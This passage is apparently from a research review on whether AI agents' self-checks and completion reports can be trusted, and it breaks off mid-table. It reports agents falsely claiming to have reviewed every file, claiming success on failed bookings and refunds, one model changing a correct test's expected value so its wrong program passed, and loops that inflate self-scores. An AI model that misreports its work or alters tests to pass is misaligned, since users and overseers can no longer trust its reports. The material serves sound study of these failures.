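If c = 0.54, the best recovery rate in *RubricBench*, and m = 0.38, GPT-5's rate for its own failing tests, the agent misses 0.46 + (0.54 × 0.38) = 67% of failures. If it marked its own code as strictly as GPT-5 marked Claude Sonnet's, where m was about 0.06, it would still miss 49%, nearly all because the requirement was never in the rubric. These figures come from different tasks, so they only illustrate how an agent could mark every item fairly and still accept broken work.

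## How far can an agent's own verdict that it is done be trusted?

The 67% above combines results from two unrelated tests. To measure the same thing on real tasks, researchers have to let an agent finish its work, record the result of its own check, and determine separately whether the work was right. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. The agents used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and six versions of Qwen.

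### What ten agents' checks revealed

Each agent attempted every task three times. Three language models read the records, marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, and noted whether its first round of checks exposed an error. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and used the official test results as the reference label. In one case, an agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n. It wrote a full proof and ran a proof checker, which rejected it. The replay confirmed that this first solution was wrong, and the agent's revised proof passed.

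| Metric | What it measures | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Share of first solutions that the agent checks | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Verification outcome rate | Share of checks that give a usable result | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| Error detection rate | Share of wrong solutions in which the check exposes an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Error-signal precision | Share of solutions with an exposed error that really are wrong | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
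| Correct pass rate | Share of correct solutions that pass the check | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Verification pass reliability | Share of passing solutions that are correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Repair success rate | Share of wrong solutions with an exposed error that the agent turns into correct ones | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

The agents checked their work almost every time, although their standing instructions did not ask them to. When a check flagged an error, it was nearly always real. But about 38% of wrong solutions passed the agents' own checks, and a solution that passed was almost as likely to be wrong as right.

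The labelling rules suggest that the 38% reflects weak checks rather than leniency. The models that read the records counted an error as exposed whenever a check's output revealed it, even if the agent overlooked it at first. A wrong solution therefore passed only when the agent's checks did not reveal the error. In the invoice example, the agent might confirm that the spreadsheet exists and opens, which Luo and colleagues' rules count as a pass even though the check is narrow. Self-preference might lead an agent to choose easy checks, but the study did not test that.

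The same rule makes the repair rate harder to interpret, because an agent that ignored an error message would count as having failed to repair the error. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 records with human-corrected labels, the three models were right 77% to 87% of the time.

Agents can still correct a solution after the first check. On average, 31.93% of first solutions were correct, and 57.34% of runs ended with a correct one. Agents with higher repair rates had higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98, though part of that correlation arises because repaired solutions count towards final accuracy.

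Luo and colleagues propose Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, a training method to improve checking and repair. A smaller model, the student, works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong. A stronger model (GLM-5.2) then takes over the same session with instructions to check the solution, repair any fault and check again. Luo and colleagues keep the runs that end correctly, delete the instructions, and train the student to reproduce only the stronger model's part. It is more common to train the student on the stronger model's complete runs, but the student then learns to check the stronger model's solutions, which may contain different errors from the student's own.

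The new method raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on TerminalBench from 46.44% to 63.30%, compared with 55.06% after training on complete runs. The other two students, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, gained 9.74 and 11.61 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which the training had not targeted, training on complete runs lowered the three students' scores by 6 to 26 points, while the new method's effects ranged from a loss of 2.20 points to a gain of 4.27.

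Better checking accounts for only part of the improvement. The students' first solutions were correct 5.50 points more often, and what they did afterwards added another 7.24 points. Luo and colleagues don't break that second figure down into better detection and better repair.

### Why an agent's approval can mean so little

How much a pass is worth depends on the check and on how often the agent gets the work right in the first place. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are correct. It accepts 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones:

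correct and accepted = 40 × 0.95 = 38

wrong and accepted = 60 × 0.60 = 36

Of the 74 accepted results, 38 are correct, or about 51%. Without the check, a user would have had a 40% chance of receiving correct work, so the agent's approval raises that chance by only 11 percentage points. Approval is about as reliable on TerminalBench, where fewer of the agents' first solutions are correct (32%) but fewer of the wrong ones pass the check (38%).

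If the agent got 80 attempts right and its check stayed the same, it would accept 76 correct results and 12 wrong ones, so 86% of its accepted work would be correct. A more capable agent's verdicts can therefore be more reliable even if it is no better at finding errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.60% of its wrong first solutions, while the small Qwen3.5-9B's checks exposed 69.75%. But GPT-5.5 got 49.24% of its first solutions right and Qwen only 12.02%, so 64.21% of the solutions that passed GPT-5.5's checks were correct, compared with 29.75% for Qwen. The stronger model's remaining errors may also be subtler, as GPT-5's failures were in the rubric study.

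### Asking for a probability

A developer could ask the agent how likely its work is to be correct, and send the doubtful cases to a person. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent running the same model then estimated the chance that the patch was correct. It could read the patch and the surrounding code but could not run anything.

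Gemini solved 22% of the tasks but gave its patches an average 77% chance of success. GPT solved 35% and predicted 73%, and Claude solved 27% and predicted 61%.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked an agent for estimates before the work began, based only on the task and the existing code. In another version, they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving its estimate. The table shows the average overestimate in percentage points and the AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

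| Model | Overestimate: before work, after work, after looking for bugs | AUROC: before work, after work, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35, 39, 26 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77, 55, 40 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34, 20 | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, even though the agent had less information at that point. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. The differences also don't show that early estimates are more realistic, since Gemini's averaged 99%.

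One possible explanation is that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In a task about a browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. The reviewing agent later found the patch's logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

Estimates made partway through were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its real success rate. But it fell by about as much on tasks Claude went on to solve as on those it failed.

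Looking for bugs reduced the overestimates by 13 to 15 points. For GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount for working and broken patches (11 and 12 points), so a developer could get the same benefit by lowering the ordinary estimates. The estimates fell more for broken patches than for working ones with Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8). Those gaps are too small to be significant with this sample, but gaps of this kind would help a developer decide which patches to inspect. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

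Even the best of these AUROC scores is far below the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues report for patches judged in a fresh context. The SWE-bench Pro tasks are harder, and the difference suggests that a judge that sorts patches well on one benchmark may not do so on another. The reviewing agents in this study worked separately from the agents that wrote the patches, so self-attribution bias is unlikely to explain their overconfidence.

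### Claims of completion

Users often see only the agent's final report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, examined whether such reports are true. They gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service, and checked the record of each run to see which files the model had opened. A file counted as opened if the model saw a single line unique to that file. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

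In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The combined share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to share the work among subagents, more runs covered every file, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading.

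The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Those that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review had gaps. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so these rates don't describe agents' work in general.

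Reports from everyday programming contain fewer problems, though still many. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from recorded sessions with developers and compared their claims with records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the sample doesn't include company codebases.

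Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Fixing a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user, with a median of three.

In one of these cases, the agent was updating an existing pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a branch (a separate line of changes) in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to a new branch in the main project. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. After investigating, the agent uploaded the same work to the contributor's branch, and the conflicts cleared.

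The agent's work was sound but did not fulfill the request. Even an unbiased judge could have read the code and test results and correctly approved both. Only the state of the pull request would have shown that the task was unfinished.

Customer-service agents also claim success on tasks they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a benchmark with a database that shows whether the agent really changed a booking or issued a refund. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. In telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result independently, they did so in 3% of failed runs. Telecom was the only setting with such a check, so some other feature of its tasks may explain part of the difference.

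Advani found a higher rate in a second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents complete tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping. Agents recorded a success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs where they gave a verdict on their own result. But those runs came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out agent designs that always recorded a success.

### How much of this is self-preference?

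These failure rates alone aren't enough to answer that question, because Luo, Smyth and Yang and their colleagues compared each agent's checks or claims with what it had done. They did not compare how a model judges its own work with how it judges other models' work.

Kaddour and colleagues did make the comparison, using 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average chance of 74% and Gemini's 51%, which looks like strong self-preference. However, Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both judges preferred GPT's patches, which may well have been better, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks. The formula from the forum discussion of self-attribution bias, which cancels out the quality of the work and the strictness of the judges, gives

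favouritism = (74 + 72) / 2 − (51 + 91) / 2 = 73 − 71 = 2 points

The measured self-preference effect is much smaller than the overestimates of 39 and 55 points. The test covered only 25 tasks and two models, so the real effect could be much larger or smaller, but Kaddour and colleagues' conclusion that self-preference can't explain the overconfidence seems right. The judges were also overconfident about each other's patches.

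A comparison on medical images found a much larger difference. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about the images, then asked each model in a new conversation whether a given answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high.

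If a judge accepts another model's wrong answers 60% of the time, its odds of accepting them are 1.5 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32, it would accept 78% of its own wrong answers, and with a ratio of 8.53, it would accept 93%.

Much of this difference may come from shared mistakes. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the models gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. The adjustment did not separate those cases from favouritism towards the judge's own text. The models were also small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they answered single questions instead of carrying out tasks as agents.

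In the base-rate example, suppose the agent accepts 60% of its own wrong work but only 50% of another model's. Removing this bias would reduce the number of wrong results it accepts from 36 to 30 and raise the share of accepted work that is correct from 51% to 56%. If the agent instead accepted 38% of its own wrong work and 1.9% of other models', which are GPT-5's acceptance rates for failing tests on LiveCodeBench, removing the bias would raise the share from about 63% to 97%. The 97% is an upper limit, because some of GPT-5's errors were also hard for other judges to spot. The effect of self-preference on an agent therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, and no study has yet measured it for agents that carry out and check a whole task.

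### Other reasons for accepting failed work

The agent in the invoice example could wrongly accept its work for several reasons, and an impartial judge would correct only some of them:

| Cause | What happens in the invoice example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The agent would reject the same code if another model had written it. | An impartial judge |
| Inability to find the error | The agent reads the code and doesn't see that it ignores the customer filter. | A more capable judge, or one with different weaknesses |
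| Misread request | The agent takes "current filters" to mean the date filter. | The user, or a judge that reads the request differently |
| Missing evidence | Nobody opens the page with a customer selected. | Running the feature |
| Training that rewards apparent success | The agent hasn't tested the administrators' download but reports that it works. | Comparing the report with the record of the work |

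A language model can fail to notice that a task is incomplete even when it is judging another model's work. Advani gave records of tau2-bench runs to five judge models, four of which had produced none of the runs. Across five prompts, no judge's AUROC for separating false claims of success from real ones exceeded 0.65, even when the judge also had the full task specification. Confident phrases in the agent's last message made the judges more likely to consider a run complete, whether or not it was. An agent that rereads its own confident phrases might be misled in the same way, even if it doesn't favour its own work.

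In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 programming sessions for cases where a developer objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118 cases. The agent had misread the request in 26.95% of them and had reported inaccurately on its own work in 22.58%. A case can belong to several categories, and the search missed developers who fixed the problem without objecting. In 44.10% of the misread requests, the developer had left out something important. One agent, for instance, took a request for pagination to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages.

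If an agent misunderstands a problem, tests it writes from the same misunderstanding won't catch the mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which studies programs that simulate how materials deform under load, describes a run in which Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of the material and used that interpretation in both its code and the expected results in its tests.

**Missing evidence.** In the file reviews, agents reported 83.2% of planted defects when they had read all the lines needed to identify them, but only 1.8% when they hadn't. The agents could therefore have found most of the defects they missed. Yang and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon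 as the user tried it.

A judge may not use the evidence it is given. When Jin and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar one, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before.

When an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, the record of its actions is in the same conversation, so the difficulty of finding a subtle error doesn't explain the false claim well. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward answers that look complete, because a grader who sees only the final report can't tell finished work from a convincing claim. A grader might even score an honest admission of incomplete work lower than a false claim to have finished. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3.

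OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the reviews they didn't complete. The training may still have helped, since nobody tested the same models without it, and the review tasks, unlike the training tasks, were possible to complete.

The cause can be hard to identify from a single run. In another of the material simulations, a test had the correct expected value for a stress, but Kimi K3's program produced a different one. Kimi K3 replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output. It may have treated its program as more reliable than the test, or training may have taught it to make tests pass. A researcher could check for self-preference by giving Kimi K3 the same failing test with another model's program and seeing whether it changes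 the expected value as readily.

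## What happens when a kind verdict feeds the next round of work?

An agent that works in a loop changes its work, scores the new version, and uses that verdict to decide whether to keep the version and whether to stop. A wrong verdict can do more damage here than in a single self-check, because later rounds build on whichever version the agent kept.

Suppose the agent in the invoice example gives its first version 6 out of 10. It tidies the column names and scores the result 7, then adds a progress bar and scores that 8. If its pass mark is 8, it stops too early and reports success, although the file still ignores the customer filter. If it has no pass mark, it may keep polishing, raising its score without improving the result, until one of its changes breaks something that worked.

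Leniency towards its own work makes an agent stop too early more often. If the agent adds the same bonus to every version, the bonus doesn't change which version scores highest, but the score reaches the pass mark sooner. False progress comes from errors that vary between versions. Let

score = quality + error

and suppose that every version has a true quality of 6, while the error is −1, 0 or +1 with equal chance. The first version's score averages 6. If the agent makes five revisions and keeps whichever of the six versions scored highest, that version's score averages 6.91, because at least one of the six will probably have an error of +1. The score has risen by almost a point, the work is no better, and the judge has shown no favouritism.

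### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from 2023 made such loops popular. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues), one model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it using the comments. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues) adds a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In a text game, for example, an agent failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the next attempt it went straight there and succeeded.

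Much of Reflexion's feedback came from outside the model. On questions about Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the correct one and reported whether they matched. In the text game, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, the best-known result, with a fixed rule that made it start again if it kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. In programming, the agent ran its code against up to six tests, but it had written them itself.

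On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent stopping too early when a wrong program passed the agent's own tests. Of the programs that passed those tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP.

Early stopping can't fully explain the fall, however. If the agent wrongly approves its first program and stops, the user receives the same program as without the loop, so accuracy doesn't change. Unless the three-point fall is noise, the agent must also have replaced some correct programs with wrong ones. It had many chances to do so, because 59% of the MBPP programs that failed its tests were correct. And when the exercises were in Rust, another programming language, 16% of the passing MBPP programs were again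 wrong, but Reflexion raised accuracy from 70.9% to 75.4%.

Shinn and colleagues also tried the loop without tests on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in a single attempt, 68% with the full method, and 52% with notes but no tests. Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was finished, so it kept editing, and some of its edits made the programs worse. This is an early example of a loop doing worse than a single attempt, although the difference was only four programs.

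### Reasoning loops without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that several reported successes in self-correction had depended on outside help. Some earlier experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. The researchers tested the same kind of loop with and without that help, having the model answer a question, review its answer and answer again for up to two rounds.

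| Model and task | First answer | After two rounds alone | When the answer key stopped the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key helps because it prevents the model from changing correct answers. The commonsense questions were also multiple choice, so a model told that its last answer was wrong can get closer to the right one by elimination.

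A loop without a key has to repair more answers than it spoils. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, d the share of right answers that the loop spoils, and u the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

new accuracy = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × u

GPT-4 initially answered 95.5% of the maths problems correctly. Even if it had corrected half of its wrong answers, its score would have fallen if it had also changed more than about 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. A strong model has far more right answers to lose than errors to fix, so its checks have to be very accurate before another round is worthwhile.

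The size of the drop also depended on the model and the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo started at 91.5% on the maths problems and ended between 90.0% and 91.0% with three different review prompts, while Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%. All models except GPT-3.5 were tested on samples of 200 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. Asking a model to look for problems may itself push it to change its answer.

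Huang and colleagues found a different weakness in one of Self-Refine's tests, where the model had to write a text containing a long list of given words. The prompt for the first draft was less explicit about the task than the feedback prompt. With the original prompts, the loop raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and the loop lowered it to 75.1%. At least part of the earlier gain therefore came from telling the model more about the task.

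A fair comparison also has to account for the extra computation. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Ten rounds of translation

A fall in accuracy does not show what happens to the model's opinion of its work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured both over as many as ten rounds of revision. They tested six models on translation into English, writing with required words, and maths. A model scored its own output, revised it, and kept the revision only if its own score improved. Their measure was

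bias = average of (the model's score for its output − the true score)

A perfect translation scored 0, each minor error cost 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25.

In one case, GPT-4 had to translate a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. It wrote that four non-diabetic rats had developed diabetes. GPT-4 and a human rater both scored the translation −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated", but the rats still developed diabetes. The human score stayed at −11, while GPT-4 raised its own score to a perfect 0.

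A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds of it. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. None of the three had measurably improved its translations. One rater and one language are limited evidence, but an automatic comparison with human translations showed the same pattern across four languages. By another automatic measure, the revised texts became more fluent and easier to understand, which may be why the models rated them higher.

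Xu and colleagues call the effect self-bias, but they did not ask the models to score other models' revisions under the same conditions. Their measure therefore includes errors that the judge would have missed in anyone's translation. It also includes the selection effect described above, because the loop kept only revisions with a higher score. Selection can have a strong effect even without rewriting. In another experiment, each of three models produced several translations of a sentence and picked the one it scored highest. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32, the bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9 points for a small Llama 2 model, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeek.

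Accurate feedback led to real improvement. Xu and colleagues gave the models error reports from a program that had access to a human translation. The reports listed each error's location, type and severity, but not the correction. With this feedback, the human score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. GPT-4 could write a good translation once something else had found the errors, but the program needs a correct translation to compare against, which few users have.

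In the writing task, the loop worked at first and then stalled. Only about 2% of GPT-3.5's first drafts included all the required words, and the model easily identified the missing ones. Its bias rose sharply around the fifth round, when about 20% of its texts were complete. The remaining omissions were probably harder to detect by then, so the model's scores for its own texts kept rising after the texts had stopped improving.

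### Five rounds of essay editing

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model act as author and another as judge. They removed the selection step, so every edit became the starting point for the next round, whatever its score. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The term usually describes something that happens during training, but here the model's parameters never changed.

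The experiment began with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 both revised and scored the essays for five rounds, using a 1 to 10 scale and a rubric for grammar, depth, detail and style. Twenty-three human readers used the same rubric, with three scoring each essay. No reader saw two versions of the same essay, so readers could not simply reward signs of revision.

GPT-3.5 and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's scores then rose well above the readers', and in the last round they stayed high while the readers' scores fell. The two agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores rose steadily. On the other qualities, the readers' scores either stopped rising after the first round or fell in the last few. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds too, so its editing helped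 somewhat.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the author make the same mistakes about quality because they are the same model. But when they had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. That copy had the same weaknesses as the judge in the loop, so the conversation must have contributed to the inflated scores. Khullar and colleagues found a similar contrast between patches in a model's own turn and the same patches in a fresh context.

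Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the judge and author could see. When both saw the same number, there was a clear gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the readers', and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that sharing a history matters more than its length, although each arrangement had only 23 essays. The judge and author were always the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a different judge, given the same conversation, would have scored closer to the readers.

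These are old models, and some later evidence is more favourable to self-correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* argues that ordinary models can already correct errors and that training them to reason at length strengthens this ability. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares a method that keeps the steps already judged sound with Self-Refine, which starts each new solution from scratch. Keeping those steps avoids rewriting good work, but it also makes a wrongly approved step more likely to stay. Agents that can run their work have an advantage over all these text-only loops, and the terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied repaired many of their wrong first solutions.

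### Six rounds with simulated customers

Running the work helps only if the run shows what the user cares about. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested loops where the run does not. This was a pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model and three runs for each arrangement.

The agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. After each edit, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up, based on four features of the site: whether it had a clear button, page size, number of steps, and text length. The simulator used the same random numbers throughout each run, so chance could not make a harmful edit look like an improvement. The simulator ran on a separate network, and Park and Choi confirmed before every run that the agent could not reach it.

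They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit. In the first, the agent's own claim was enough. In the second, a stronger model decided after reading the agent's summary, the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject edits by default and warned that attractive additions could make the page too heavy. In the third, the loop kept an edit only if the simulated signups rose. Whenever a loop rejected an edit, it restored the previous version of the site.

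Each arrangement ran three times for six cycles, making 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

| What decided whether to keep an edit | Edits kept, out of 18 | Kept edits that brought no gain | Average peak signups | Average final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
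| The simulated signups | 8 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The judge accepted 9 of the 18 edits, and 4 of those 9 (44%) lowered signups. It accepted 5 of the 8 edits that helped and 4 of the 10 that brought no gain. That is somewhat better than accepting everything, but with 18 edits the difference could easily be chance. The 0% in the last row is true by definition, since that loop kept an edit only if signups rose.

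In one run, signups rose from 33 to 104 after the agent removed two steps from the process, rewrote the page with a clear button and removed an email check. The agent then added praise from users, an email field on the front page and a named testimonial. It claimed that each would help, the loop kept all three, and signups fell to 91. These later edits looked as sensible as the early ones, and nothing in the files showed that they had done harm.

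### Bias or missing evidence?

Park and Choi describe the problem as self-evaluation bias, but their strongest evidence concerns the information available to the judge. The judge had the full text of the site and could work out the size of the page, for example, but not how much that size mattered to the simulated visitors. In one case it accepted a new banner with a list of benefits, and signups fell by 23. It also rejected 3 of the 8 edits that helped. Leniency would explain why it accepted bad edits but not why it rejected good ones, whereas a lack of information can explain both.

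A second task made success visible in the work. The site now had to meet five listed requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge accepted no edit that failed to increase the number of requirements met. The judge had the same abilities as before but now had the evidence it needed. (In an earlier version of this test, 17% of the edits it accepted brought no gain. Park and Choi traced this to cut-off files and corrected it before the final runs.)

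On the visible task, 50% of the edits kept under the self-verdict still achieved nothing, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Park and Choi built that loop to accept any edit for which the agent gave a reason, and each cycle called for another edit even after the site had met every requirement. The agent never had to judge its edit carefully against the list of requirements. Park and Choi also didn't have it judge the same edits presented as another model's work, which would have tested for self-preference.

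Passing the visible checks also shows success only on what those checks cover. Park and Choi describe SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that compares coding agents' results on tests they can see with their results on hidden tests. The gap between the two grew steeply as tasks got longer.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the simulator. Park and Choi chose how much each feature mattered, and more of the agent's edits would have worked if they had made praise from users raise signups. They acknowledge this and claim only that the gap exists. After drafting their plan, they also broadened their main definition to include harmful edits as well as those with exactly no effect. Under the original definition, the rate on the signup task was zero for all three arrangements, because every bad edit the loops kept was harmful. The new definition makes more sense, but Park and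 Choi had not formally fixed their plan in advance.

The signup count was an imperfect measure of success too. It rewarded removing the email check, although that might have left a real business with fake accounts. The judge rejected one such edit for that reason, and the study counted the rejection as an error.

Park and Choi built the experiment after watching a real web service run an agent for six weeks. The agent approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. It noticed the lack of progress, but the loop continued because its criterion was new analysis, and an analysis of the stagnation counted as new. This is a single case without a control, but it shows that an agent can describe its failure accurately and still approve its own work.

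### When a summary closes a requirement

Long-running agents can also lose track of a requirement when software replaces the older turns of a session with a summary. Suppose the summary of the invoice task includes the line "administrators' download unchanged: done". In the next round, the agent reads the summary and checks only the items still open. The line was wrong when the agent wrote it, but the code that contradicts it is no longer in the agent's context, and nothing prompts the agent to look again.

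Ticking an item off after one check makes a missed failure more likely to survive. Suppose a check misses a particular failure 40% of the time. If the agent repeats the check in three rounds and the misses are independent, the failure has a 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, chance of surviving all three. If the agent ticks the item off after the first round, the chance stays at 40%. In practice, repeating the check would help less than this, because the same model tends to miss the same things. But closing an item also hides new damage. If the download really was unchanged in the first round and an edit in the third round breaks it, the summary will still list it as done.

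This effect is inferred from how such loops work and has not been measured. Park and Choi give a related warning from their experience with the web service: summaries passed from session to session lose more information each time, and an agent that overwrites its own progress record can turn a past failure into a success. They recommend files that the agent can add to but not alter, though they say their experiment did not test this advice. Such files would preserve the original request and the results of earlier checks, but a false "done" would also remain until the agent or someone else tested the download again.

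## What makes a self-check more trustworthy?

A fall in measured self-preference doesn't show that a judge has improved, because its verdicts may only have become more random. A judge that chose between its own work and a rival's by tossing a coin would show no self-preference, but its verdicts would be worthless. A developer who tries a remedy therefore needs to measure both how much the judge favours its own work and how often its verdicts match the reference label.

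The second measure matters more for the agent with the invoice download. The agent might accept the broken feature because it is lenient towards its own code, but it may also have misread "current filters" or never opened the page with a customer selected, and a remedy for leniency would not fix either of those problems.

### Steering the judge's internal activity

The most direct attack on self-preference edits the judge's hidden states while it reads, a technique called activation steering. *Breaking the Mirror* tried it on Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three outside models supplied the reference labels. The simpler of two methods subtracts one average hidden state from another:

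direction = average over fair votes − average over undeserved votes for itself

Two methods for reducing self-preference add a small multiple of a direction to the judge's hidden state during each comparison. One of them learns the direction by adjusting it step by step until the fair verdict becomes more likely. When the prompt hid who had written the summaries, each method reversed 97% of the judge's undeserved votes for its own summaries. A prompt that warned the judge about its bias reversed none.

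Both methods also reversed correct votes. The learned direction reversed 47% of the judge's deserved votes for itself and 50% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5. To see what this does to accuracy, suppose a judge casts 20 undeserved votes for itself, 40 deserved votes for itself and 40 correct votes for its rival. Its work deserves to win 40 times but wins 60 times, a bias of 20 points. Applying the published rates to these 100 votes gives:

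| Change to the judge | Votes for itself | Bias, in points | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | +20 | 80 |
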